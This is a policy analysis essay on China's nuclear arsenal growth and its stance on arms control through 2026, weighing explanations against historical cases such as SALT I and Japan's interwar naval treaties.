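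Zhang considers fissile material a weaker constraint than analysts often assume. That opinion deserves weight because Zhang's estimates of China's plutonium and uranium production are among those other analysts rely on. Some American estimates also allow for a larger arsenal. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, calculated in 2021 that China could make 1,270 warheads by 2030, and at least twice as many if it used designs that needed less plutonium or replaced some of the plutonium with uranium. James Howe, another American analyst, estimated in 2019 that China already had material for 3,878 warheads, enough for parity without any new production, but this figure is far above the rest. Yeaw himself estimated with John Swegle in 2021 that China had enough plutonium for between 860 and 1,300 weapons, well short of the American stockpile.

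Substantially new warhead designs would probably require nuclear tests, according to Kristensen and colleagues, and China has signed the treaty banning such tests, though it has not ratified it. In February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret test in June 2020. China denied it. The organisation that monitors the treaty detected two small seismic events on the day of the alleged test but could not establish their cause.

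Zhang calls parity impossible, even if China has plenty of material for warheads. Zhang also sees limits in the readiness of China's forces and in its submarines. A country can store enough plutonium for thousands of warheads and still have too few missiles, crews and quiet submarines to use them.

### Whether Beijing wants parity

Many American officials believe China is seeking parity. DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said in 2026 that China was pursuing an arsenal "close to that of the United States and Russia". In September 2025, President Trump told American generals that China would be equal in five years. Officials seldom publish the evidence for such claims, partly because it could reveal their sources, so outsiders cannot tell whether secret intelligence supports the claims. The Pentagon's 2025 report describes a more modest purpose. It says the Chinese military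 sees itself as weaker than the American one and is modernising its nuclear forces to offset that weakness, and above all to deter or restrain American involvement in a war over Taiwan.

Chinese military writing gives little support to the officials' claim. *Chinese Views of the Changing Nuclear Balance* (Radzinsky 2021) found that military authors rarely treat numerical parity as an important threshold. They ask instead whether the force can survive an attack, get through defences and respond to orders. They mostly use *he junshi*, the term for nuclear parity, to mean that each side can deter the other. Emma Cheng's study for the Center for Global Security Research reports that Chinese authors class their country as a "medium nuclear power", and that a 2023 survey by another American research centre found nobody advocating parity in Chinese writings. Many of these authors regard the Soviet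 Union's arms race with the United States as a mistake to avoid. *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a similar standard in official policy, citing a 2006 defence white paper that called for a "lean and efficient" arsenal.

But these writings are better evidence of what Chinese strategists are allowed to publish than of what Xi wants. The silo fields surprised many Chinese experts, so their earlier views could not have revealed the plan. Cheng also cites an American comparison of the 2017 and 2020 editions of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook. The 2020 edition omitted references to limits on China's nuclear forces that had appeared in the 2017 edition.

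Radzinsky also concludes that if Chinese planners do not aim for parity, they have no reason to stop when they reach it, a point American debates about parity tend to miss. A standard such as survivability could justify 600 warheads or 4,000, depending on what the United States builds. The pursuit of respect sets no fixed number either. In 2020 Hu Xijin, then editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, called for 1,000 warheads to "shape the attitudes" of American elites. His reasoning would allow for 2,000 if 1,000 failed to impress them, although he later dismissed the idea that China would match Russia's arsenal.

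Some scholars think China's goal could change as it grows stronger. The Heritage Foundation's *Advantage Over Parity* says China is unlikely to be satisfied with equality, but it also quotes a more cautious study by David Logan and Phillip Saunders. They judged that China was most likely seeking a secure second-strike capability and a "nuclear shield", but that a desire for great-power status might lead it to seek parity in the long run. Kakihara (2026) goes further, proposing a three-phase model in which China starts with minimum deterrence from a position of inferiority and pursues parity as part of the second phase. But Zhao's evidence that Beijing expects the United States to keep the larger and more advanced arsenal suggests that China's leaders are not yet planning for equality.

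The evidence favours Cheng's judgement that parity is probably not China's goal, but that nobody can rule it out while China refuses to say where the buildup will end. Cheng lists increased production of fissile material and China's projected expansion as signs of a move towards parity, but both would look much the same if Beijing wanted only 1,000 or 1,500 warheads. Adding several hundred warheads a year, or starting a large programme to put many warheads on each silo missile, would be much harder to explain unless parity were the goal. It would also suggest a move towards parity if China's leaders began to describe their country as a great nuclear power instead of a medium one.

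## What China has said and done about limits since 2019

China's nuclear stockpile has more than doubled since 2019. If a larger arsenal makes Beijing readier to accept arms control, its diplomacy over those seven years should show some sign of it. The table lists the main events with the stockpile estimates closest in date. The estimates are rough, so the overall rise matters more than any single number.

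| Date | Estimated stockpile | Event | Risk reduction | Capability limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 290 | China hosts the five recognised nuclear powers | Revives regular consultations | – |
| July 2020 | 320 | Fu Cong answers Washington | Offers talks among the five | Refuses unless the US cuts to China's level |
| January 2022 | 320 to 400 | Five-power statement | Joins a declaration | – |
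| November 2023 | 400 to 600 | Talks with the US | Holds one meeting | – |
| July 2024 | about 600 | China suspends the talks | Withdraws | – |
| September 2024 | about 600 | Missile test in the Pacific | Gives advance notice | – |
| November 2025 | 600 to 620 | White paper | Accepts voluntary measures | Largest arsenals must cut first |
| October 2026 | about 620 | Foreign Ministry answers Trump | – | Refuses |
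| November 2026 | about 620 | Shenzhen summit | Promises a dialogue | Accepts none |

China has moved back and forth on risk reduction, but its public position on capability limits is the same as when it had half as many warheads.

### Fu Cong's offer

In 2020 the first Trump administration wanted China to join its arms talks with Russia. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna that June, China stayed away, and the Americans set out empty chairs with Chinese flags, as The Washington Times (2020) reported.

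Fu Cong, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, answered on 8 July that China would "be happy to participate the next day" if the United States was ready to come down to China's level. He added that this was not going to happen. CNN (2020) calculated that the United States would have had to give up more than 4,500 warheads to reach that level, a figure that probably includes retired ones.

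Fu was in effect proposing a common ceiling at China's own level, and his terms become easier for Washington to meet as China builds. The buildup could therefore bring a deal closer even if China's position never changed. But no American president is likely to cut the US arsenal to 620 or 1,000 warheads while Russia keeps 4,400, and Fu was probably refusing politely. The State Department nevertheless welcomed what it called China's "commitment to engage in arms control negotiations" and announced an invitation to talks in Vienna, which China never joined.

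At the same briefing, Fu also said China was ready to discuss strategic stability and nuclear risk reduction with the other four recognised nuclear powers, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*. This matters more for Wu's argument, because China then had about 320 warheads and had begun work on its silo fields only four months earlier. In January 2019 it had also hosted the conference that revived the five powers' consultations. So its willingness to talk about risk reduction did not depend on a large arsenal. Wu's argument can still hold for practical measures, which reveal more than talks do.

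In a statement from the same period, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it "neither realistic nor reasonable" to ask China to join three-way negotiations. It urged Washington to extend New START and then make further substantial cuts, which it said would create the conditions for other nuclear powers to take part. Washington and Moscow took the easier step in 2021 by extending the treaty for five years, but they did not agree to further cuts, and China did not change its position.

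### Talks that started and stopped

In January 2022 the leaders of the five powers declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. China takes credit for promoting the statement, which was also meant to help avoid arms races.

Chinese and American officials met in November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control. China declined to arrange a second meeting, and in July 2024 it suspended the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

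The size of the arsenal cannot explain this reversal. China had no fewer warheads in July 2024 than in November 2023, so by Wu's reasoning it should have been at least as comfortable talking. Zhao's account, in which the political relationship comes first, fits better. But Taiwan isn't a complete explanation, since the United States had sold it arms for decades and China still came to the November meeting. Beijing may have decided that the talks offered it little and used the arms sales as a reason to stop. It may also have wanted a concession from Washington in return for the next meeting, the tactic Feng describes.

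China still offered some forms of reassurance after it left the talks. That same July it called again for the five powers to sign a treaty on mutual no first use. In September 2024 it notified what it called the relevant countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. This was a practical risk-reduction measure, but China was free to repeat or drop it. China has a standing agreement with Russia to exchange such notices, but the government mentions none with the United States in its white paper.

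The launch fits both Wu's view and Zhao's. A country that trusts its forces can risk announcing a test, as Wu would expect. But firing a missile far into the Pacific also displays strength, and advance notice helps ensure that foreign governments are watching.

### The white paper of November 2025

China had nearly twice as many warheads when it issued the white paper as when Fu spoke, yet its condition had hardly changed. The countries with the largest arsenals still had to make deep cuts before others joined. In *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, Mokry (2026) compared the white paper with China's 1995 and 2005 arms control white papers and found the principles "remarkably consistent". Mokry also found nothing in the new paper on numerical ceilings or verification, and no explanation of how China decides what minimum force it needs.

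The government promises in the white paper that China will never enter a nuclear arms race in spending or numbers. If it means this literally, it would lose little by accepting a ceiling well below the American stockpile. Its silence about ceilings suggests that it wants to remain free to build more weapons, perhaps because it does not know how far American missile defences will develop.

China officially supports one limit on capabilities, a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. It wants all the key countries to take part and insists on negotiating in the Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block a treaty because decisions require consensus. Such a ban would freeze each country's supply of weapons material. Supporting it requires no sacrifice from China now, but that would change if the treaty neared completion, because China would probably need more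 plutonium to go far beyond 1,000 warheads.

The white paper leaves more room for risk reduction. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests that China may be more open to voluntary measures now that it is more confident its arsenal can survive a first strike, which would support Wu. But the government writes that no risk-reduction measure suits every country and that each country should decide for itself how transparent to be. It also says that creating crises and then asking for measures to reduce nuclear risks is hypocritical.

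Many of the measures China cites to its credit are also old. China and Russia promised not to target each other in 1994, China and the United States did the same in 1998, and all five powers followed in 2000. China could make these promises with a small arsenal because nobody can check where a missile is aimed. The 2022 statement and the 2024 launch notice are the main additions since the silo construction began, and neither gives another country any right to information.

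### New START's expiry and the test accusation

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two governments negotiated a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association. Six days after the treaty expired, the Chinese spokesman Lin Jian urged Washington to resume its strategic stability talks with Moscow and discuss what should follow the treaty, the Chinese news site Guancha reports in *特朗普称正与中俄讨论“无核化”，炒作“中国5年内将超美”* (2026). Beijing has good reason to want limits that apply to the two largest arsenals but not to its own.

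The expiry did not change China's position. In an April report on how China carries out the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Foreign Ministry described three-way disarmament talks as unfair, unreasonable and unrealistic, much as it had six years earlier. If those who want to put pressure on China are right, it should have begun to reconsider once the United States was free to deploy more warheads. China showed no public sign of doing so in the following months, but this is a weak test because the United States had not yet deployed any more.

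In the month New START expired, the United States publicly accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device in June 2020. American officials put the yield at 10 tons, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's. China denies testing, and the seismic evidence is inconclusive. If China did test, it broke the most important limit on its own weapons that it had ever signed, weeks before Fu set terms for joining talks on other limits. Washington would then want stricter inspections in any new treaty, which would make the trade-off between transparency and security harder to resolve.

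Chinese and American officials discussed the accusation quietly on the sidelines of international gatherings during 2026, and American officials told the Wall Street Journal in September that the contacts also covered China's growing arsenal. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites and that China had proposed exchanging visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied three days later that China had made the laboratory proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

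Visits to test sites would be a real step for a government that insists transparency be voluntary. But they would not support Wu's argument much, because visitors to a test site would not learn where missiles are, and China could have safely allowed visits when its arsenal was small. The five powers also held an unpublicised meeting in New York in the week of 5 October. On 8 October Yeaw repeated the test accusation at a public UN event, in a presentation that several diplomats called confrontational.

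Trump's public account of the contacts was much more hopeful than Beijing's. After visiting China in May, he told reporters that both sides had a good understanding of nuclear disarmament, though he would not say either had made a commitment. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced that Trump had called for three-way arms control talks, but China did not mention them in its account of the meeting. On 15 October Trump said he was discussing "denuclearization" with Russia and China.

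The Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied the next day that China's forces were not remotely on the scale of the American and Russian ones. She said that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, as the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026). She spoke five weeks before the Shenzhen summit.

### The Shenzhen summit

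Xi, Putin and Trump met for 80 minutes on 19 November 2026, the first joint meeting of the three countries' leaders. They issued a four-point declaration, which the Chinese government published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents repeated the 2022 formula on nuclear war and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

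The three governments agreed to no limits on any weapon and no timetable, and they did not promise to negotiate limits later. Part of the dialogue will concern proliferation to other countries, so they could spend much of their time on Iran or North Korea and very little on their own arsenals. According to Reuters, Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

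The declaration is in some ways weaker than the five-power statement of 2022, in which the leaders also said they wanted to create better conditions for disarmament. The Arms Control Association points out that the five powers have talked regularly about nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control or disarmament.

But the number of participants is new. In 2020 Fu offered to discuss risk reduction only among all five powers, and China has now agreed to discuss it with just the United States and Russia. This may be a small concession, because a group of three makes it harder for China to avoid comparisons with the two largest arsenals. It may equally be a reward, because China now appears beside the United States and Russia as one of three great nuclear powers without giving up any weapons. Wu's view fits the first interpretation, and Zhao's fits the second.

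Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports Xi's remarks at length. He said that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", which has been China's stated goal for decades. But he did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control, an omission the Arms Control Association noticed.

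It is too early to call this a change of policy. Xi was hosting both presidents, which gave him an obvious reason not to lecture them. Only weeks earlier, Mao Ning had told Washington that it must first meet its special responsibility to disarm. The omission would be stronger evidence of a change if the ministry also left the demand out of its next formal statement on disarmament.

Xi's remarks about crises may be more important. He called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms to reduce misjudgments and keep frictions from escalating. China usually prefers to improve the whole relationship first and distrusts American proposals for managing crises while the underlying disputes continue. But in Shenzhen Xi endorsed such mechanisms in front of both presidents, though he also asked the three countries to respect each other's social systems and core interests and not to challenge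 each other's red lines. He described China's aim as a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", by which he meant the relationship as a whole, as Zhao would expect.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level. By early December, the countries had not publicly named a date, agenda or delegations for the dialogue. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida later that month, according to the Associated Press article *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

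### A cut of 2,000 warheads

On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that China was building nuclear weapons at a "hot and heavy" pace and that he would love it to stop. He said the Chinese reply that they will stop, but ask whether he would reduce American weapons by 2,000. He said that would be hard for him to do.

If this describes a real request, China has specified a number for the deep cuts it demands for the first time since Fu's offer, and has said what it would do in return. The number would be lower than Fu's.

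| Stockpiled warheads | United States | China | Gap | US warheads for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3,700 | 620 | 3,080 | 6.0 |
| US cuts 2,000, China stops at 620 | 1,700 | 620 | 1,080 | 2.7 |
| US cuts 2,000, China reaches 1,000 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1.7 |
| US comes down to China's present level | 620 | 620 | 0 | 1.0 |

China would stop with little more than a third as many warheads as the United States. That would be evidence against the idea that China needs equal numbers before it accepts a limit, and it would fit Zhao's finding that Beijing expects the United States to keep the larger force.

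The effect on American forces would depend on which warheads Washington gave up. It has about 1,930 stockpiled warheads in storage, so it could cut 2,000 by giving up all of those and only 70 deployed ones. The United States could then threaten China's silos almost as well as it does today, but it would have no reserve to deploy later, which would make CSBA's plan to gain leverage by bringing warheads out of storage impossible. The cut would be easier still if retired warheads counted. The Associated Press puts the American total at more than 5,000, which implies at least 1,300 retired warheads, so Washington could cut 2,000 by scrapping those and removing about 700 from the stockpile.

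Russia is a bigger obstacle. An American stockpile of 1,700 would face 4,400 Russian warheads unless Russia also made large cuts, and the request Trump described included nothing from Russia. The American cut would not limit American missile defences either.

It isn't clear that China ever made the request. Trump did not say who made it or when, and China has not confirmed it. He may have been imagining how a negotiation would go. Sputnik's *特朗普：若与俄中达成协议 削减两千枚核弹头将是难题* (2026) has a longer version of the remarks, in which he discusses what would happen if someone asked him to cut 2,000 weapons and adds that it would probably be hard for the other side too. The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin* (2026) reported that after the summit he told Reuters that Xi agreed with him about the concept of limiting nuclear weapons, but that it was very hard for anyone with 4,000 to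 give up half. Half of 4,000 is also 2,000, so the number may simply be Trump's way of picturing a large cut. The next day he again complained about China's "hot and heavy" buildup, according to Associated Press' *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026).

If Trump's account is right and the Chinese did ask for 2,000 American warheads, Beijing still wants American cuts in return for restraint, and Xi left the demand out only in public. If they did not, nothing in the public record suggests that China has reduced its demands.

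Even if the request is real, China's motive would be unclear. Zhang could see it as evidence that China will stop building if the United States reduces its forces. Zhao could answer that Beijing risks little by setting a condition it does not expect Washington to meet, as Fu did in 2020. Washington could find out by asking Beijing to confirm the figure and say which warheads it covers.

### Taiwan, trade and Trump

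Trump pressed China to join nuclear talks in 2020 and again in 2026. China stayed away in 2020 but agreed in 2026 to a three-way dialogue, though only about risks. Its stockpile had almost doubled in between, as Wu's view would require, but its relations with Washington had also changed. In 2020 the Trump administration was attacking China's political system. In 2026 Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, their third substantial meeting of the year, and Xi described relations during Trump's presidency as "generally stable and improved". The comparison therefore cannot show whether the larger arsenal or the changed relationship led China to agree.

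China's suspension of the talks in July 2024 better separates the effect of political relations from that of arsenal size, because relations worsened while the arsenal did not shrink. It is only one case, and China's stated reason may not have been the real one, but it suggests that political disputes can outweigh whatever confidence China gains from having more warheads.

The Shenzhen declaration probably mentions nuclear weapons only because Trump apparently insisted on putting them on the agenda. His party had lost control of Congress that month, and analysts told Reuters that he came to Shenzhen to bolster his standing. A promise of dialogue was useful to him and required very little of Xi. But China had also held talks with the Biden administration in 2023, so its willingness to discuss nuclear weapons does not depend on Trump.

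There is less evidence that trade played a part in Xi's decision to agree to the dialogue. Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate better on economic matters, and warned at the summit against breaking up supply chains. Trump suggested he would press Xi to buy more American farm products. Neither government has publicly connected any of this to the nuclear dialogue. Xi may have agreed to it partly to keep relations calm while they bargain over trade, but that would be a reason to begin talks, not to accept limits.

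China has continued to refuse limits on its nuclear capabilities. All three explanations predict refusal at this stage, so it doesn't favour any of them. It is evidence against a simpler idea, that each addition to the arsenal makes China a little more willing to accept limits. If greater strength does make China more willing, it must first reach some threshold, and doubling its stockpile was not enough.

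China's response to the next large American arms sale to Taiwan may show more about its attitude to risk reduction than the summit did. If China continues the three-way dialogue anyway, confidence in its forces will look like a better explanation for its participation than good relations with Trump. If it walks out, as it did in 2024, its much larger arsenal will have done little to keep the dispute over Taiwan from disrupting the talks.

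## Whether other countries that caught up then accepted limits

The Soviet Union is the usual example of a country that built up its arsenal first and accepted limits afterwards. Radzinsky recounts that it had fewer than 50 ICBMs in 1962 and more than 1,000 in hardened silos by 1969. In 1972 it agreed to limit them. But between the world wars, Japan accepted limits while it was weaker and abandoned them as it grew stronger. Anyone who claims that, in general, catching up makes countries readier to accept limits has to explain both cases.

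### From the 1964 freeze to Vladivostok

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons and defences. The Soviet Union refused, saying that a freeze would keep it strategically inferior, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*. It also rejected a halt to the production of weapons material, because inspections might reveal the size of its stockpile.

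The Soviet suspicion that Washington wanted to lock in its lead was at least partly right. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's declassified history of its work under Johnson records a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the gap in material would narrow after 1965, and that the halt might then no longer favor the United States.

But the Soviet Union did sign some agreements while it was far behind. In June 1963 it agreed to a hotline, and that August to a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It refused two other American proposals, advance notice of military movements and observation posts, unless they formed part of general disarmament. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 explains the hotline better than any growth in Soviet forces does. This weakens the case that a country needs a secure arsenal before it will accept risk reduction, at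 least for measures that expose none of its secrets.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements, together known as SALT I, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred both countries from building a nationwide missile defence. The Interim Agreement froze the number of their missile launchers for five years.

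| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs, October 1968 | 1,054 | about 900 |
| ICBMs, start of talks in 1969 | 1,054 | about 1,000 |
| ICBMs, frozen level in 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles, existing or under construction in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missiles, ceiling in 1972 | 710 | 950 |
| Missiles and heavy bombers together, ceiling agreed in 1974 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

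The Soviet Union had kept building about 200 ICBMs a year throughout the talks, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The freeze therefore left it with 2,358 missile launchers to the United States' 1,710, about 38 per cent more. A protocol in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) let either country add submarine launchers up to its ceiling only if it retired older launchers.

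Washington accepted these unequal numbers because it had no plans to build more launchers anyway. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), prepared to explain the deal, argue that the real choice was whether to stop the Soviet lead from growing. The United States was also fitting several warheads to each missile, which would raise the number of warheads on its Minuteman ICBMs from about 1,100 to 2,100. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out that the agreement left out warheads and bombers, and the United States led in both. Moscow thus accepted limits on launchers after it had overtaken the United States in them, while it was still behind in warheads.

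By 1974 the United States was the side seeking equal numbers. The Pentagon urged President Gerald Ford to insist on them but doubted that Moscow would ever agree. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told Ford in effect to stand firm, according to an excerpt from Ford's memoirs reproduced by the Ford Presidential Library. At Vladivostok that November, Brezhnev accepted a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers for each country, of which no more than 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. The U.S. State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* lists these terms and describes them as based on "equality and equal security". The Soviet Union's missiles alone nearly filled the 2,400 ceiling.

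By 1982 the two countries had switched positions on a freeze. Brezhnev proposed one that May, but President Ronald Reagan had already rejected the idea because he believed the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". Moscow had made much the same objection 18 years earlier.

### What brought Moscow to sign

Before the talks began, Time reported that Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on America, thought the closing of the gap would make it easier for both countries to act on their interest in limits. (His son, Alexey Arbatov, proposed the missile ceiling in 2014.) According to a U.S. Defense Department history, the Nixon administration joined the talks because strategic parity had arrived.

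Parity made it possible for Moscow to accept a freeze in 1972, but it doesn't explain why Moscow wanted one, since it was adding 200 missiles a year and could have continued. *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces* (1968), a declassified intelligence estimate from the U.S. State Department, gives two reasons. The first was economic: strategic weapons took about half of Soviet military spending and used scarce resources that the civilian economy needed. The second was strategic. The United States was about to deploy better missiles and a missile defence system, so the Soviet Union would need a large and sustained effort just to keep its position. The analysts considered the strategic reason at least as compelling as the economic one.

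The ABM Treaty removed part of that threat by limiting American defences, so Soviet planners no longer needed extra missiles to get through them. The two agreements took effect together, and the American delegation warned that the United States could have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years.

Soviet leaders had not always seen missile defence as a danger. In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why defences were destabilising, and Kosygin was "bemused", according to the National Security Archive. Five years later his government signed a treaty limiting them. Soviet leaders may have come to accept the argument, which is the kind of learning Wu hopes for in China, or they may have changed their minds because the United States had begun deploying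 its own defences in the meantime and they had more to fear.

Détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow, helped them reach the agreement. Nixon and Kissinger wanted one before the 1972 election and did not much care about the details, according to a Cornell University Press biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze. Détente explains less about why the talks began, because Moscow agreed to them in 1968, during the Vietnam War and before Nixon's election. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them. Yet Brezhnev received Nixon in May 1972, only two weeks after Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbour. China, by contrast, broke off its talks with Washington in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

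Easier verification probably mattered as well. The freeze proposed in 1964 would have required inspectors on Soviet territory, and the Soviet negotiator hinted privately that some agreement might be possible if Washington dropped that requirement. The 1972 agreements relied on satellites instead.

The evidence does not cleanly separate these causes, because all of them changed between 1964 and 1972. Moscow probably needed rough parity in launchers before it would accept limits, since it had refused a freeze that would have kept it behind. The prospect of an expensive race against better American technology is the most convincing reason it then stopped adding launchers.

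China also leads in ICBM launchers, but it faces less economic pressure than the Soviet Union did, and no treaty now limits American missile defences.

Both sides of the American debate about restraint and pressure can cite SALT I. The United States had added no missile launchers since 1967, which supports the case for restraint. But it was also multiplying its warheads and building missile defences, and the 1968 estimate suggests these programmes gave Moscow a reason to bargain. Nitze complained that Moscow had not stopped when the Americans did, and his biographer writes in *The Nitze Scenario* (Cornell University Press) that SALT failed to stop the Soviet buildup.

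Countries could also sign and keep competing. Maurer argues that American leaders used the talks to steer the arms race towards areas where the United States had the advantage, and *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* blames SALT I for encouraging a sizeable buildup of weapons it did not limit. If China followed this example, it might accept a limit on silos and put its money into submarines or multiple warheads.

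### Japan's demand for equality

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to a ratio of 5:5:3 in battleships and other large warships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, and Japan could have 315,000. In return, the two stronger powers promised Japan not to build new naval bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Without a treaty, Japan would have had to race against a much richer United States and could well have ended up with less than three-fifths of the American tonnage.

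Japan was therefore weaker, and it knew this when it signed a treaty that kept it weaker. This suggests that a country in China's position need not always refuse such terms.

By 1934 Japan no longer accepted the limits. That September the American naval attaché in Tokyo warned Washington that Japan would demand equality, according to the World War II Multimedia Database. In December Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Its government complained of its "inferior ratio" and proposed a common upper limit, as low as possible, and the abolition or drastic reduction of offensive weapons, according to *Full Security*, a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, replied that the treaties had promoted the interests of all who signed them (*Statement of the Secretary of State*, 1934).

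Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hiroshi Saito, went further, saying Japan was willing to discard half its navy if the United States and Britain accepted a common maximum, according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*. Like Fu Cong's 2020 offer, Saito's promised generous limits on a condition that the stronger countries were almost certain to reject.

At the London conference of January 1936, the other delegations rejected Japan's demand for a common limit. The British argued that a country's naval needs were not purely relative, since Britain could not strip its other territories of ships to gather its whole fleet in one distant place. The American delegate, Norman Davis, objected that a common limit ignored the countries' varying needs, as a report in Papers Past recounts. Both objections had merit, because Japan could keep its fleet close to home while Britain and the United States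 had interests in several oceans. Equal total tonnage would therefore have given Japan superiority in the western Pacific. Japan left the conference, and its spokesman blamed the other delegations' refusal of equality (Papers Past's *Naval Policy*).

The Japanese case offers some support to both sides of the debate about China. Japan's complaint about the ratio fits Wheeler's idea that China might require formal parity, and nobody can prove that Japan would have broken an equal treaty, because nobody offered it one. But Japan had conquered Manchuria in 1931 and was preparing to expand further, which casts doubt on its offer to scrap half its navy. A government that wants more territory has less reason to accept limits as its forces grow, which is close to Ellis's view of China and Taiwan.

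Politics in Tokyo had also changed. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced out many of the admirals who had supported the treaties. Japan grew stronger as the officers who had argued for restraint were defeated, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. Xi's purges and the decline of China's arms control experts are a partial parallel, although Xi has far more control over his armed forces than Japan's civilian leaders had over theirs.

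### China and the test ban

China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 can be read in two opposite ways. China stayed out of the partial ban of 1963, when it had yet to test a weapon. In the last years before the 1996 treaty it was testing about twice a year, according to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update 1999* (1999). The Nuclear Weapon Archive dates China's 45th and last announced test to 29 July 1996, less than two months before it signed. The United States had conducted 1,050 tests, about 23 for each Chinese test, and Wu says the treaty locked China's programme in at a low technical level. Those who expect a stronger China to accept limits can point out that it signed while still behind, once it had what CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* calls an effective nuclear force for self-defence. Arnett, writing for SIPRI, called the decision a watershed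 in China's arms control policy. Sceptics can answer that China stopped testing only after finishing the tests it most wanted, and that it has never ratified the treaty. The case is better evidence that China can accept limits once it considers its force sufficient than that it needs parity first, but the treaty bans only testing, and a cap on the arsenal itself would restrict China more.

### Why three powers are harder than two

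The United States and the Soviet Union could eventually agree on equal numbers because each compared itself mainly with the other. Adding China makes such an agreement much harder. According to Hvylya's *No nuclear deal can satisfy U.S., Russia and China at once*, Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution argue that the United States cannot accept limits that let Russia and China each match it, while Russia and China will not accept a combined total below the American one.

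The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Let *a*, *r* and *c* be the limits on American, Russian and Chinese warheads. If Washington insists on having as many as both rivals together, then

*a* ≥ *r* + *c*

If Beijing insists on equality with Washington, then *c* ≥ *a*. Both conditions can hold only if *r* is zero, meaning Russia has no warheads. Some examples show who would object to each solution.

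| Terms | United States | Russia | China | Russia and China together | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Two rivals outnumber the United States |
| The 1922 ratio | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 | China is inferior, and the United States is still outnumbered |
| United States equals both rivals | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | Russia and China are both inferior |

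Ramesh Thakur, an Australian specialist in international relations, made a similar point in The Japan Times (2020). He wrote that either China accepts significantly lower numbers than the United States and Russia, or they let it reach parity, and that "a third way doesn't exist".

The naval treaties show that three powers can sometimes accept such a ratio. In 1922 Britain and Japan together had eight tons of battleship for every five American tons. They had been allies since 1902, and Washington wanted the alliance to end. At the conference that set the ratio, the three countries and France signed a separate treaty that replaced the alliance, so American admirals no longer had to plan for both fleets at once. Russia and China are not formal allies today, but many American planners fear having to fight or deter them together. A political change that made this less likely would help a three-power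 treaty more than any choice of ratio.

SALT I raised a smaller version of the same problem. Moscow argued that it deserved compensation for British and French missile submarines, and claimed a right to build more of its own if America's NATO allies added to theirs. Washington rejected the claim, but Moscow signed anyway, and at Vladivostok it accepted equality with the United States alone. It could do so because the allied forces were small. Moscow's own statement of its claim allowed them at most nine submarines and 144 launchers. A Chinese force of more than 1,000 warheads would be much harder for Washington or Moscow to ignore.

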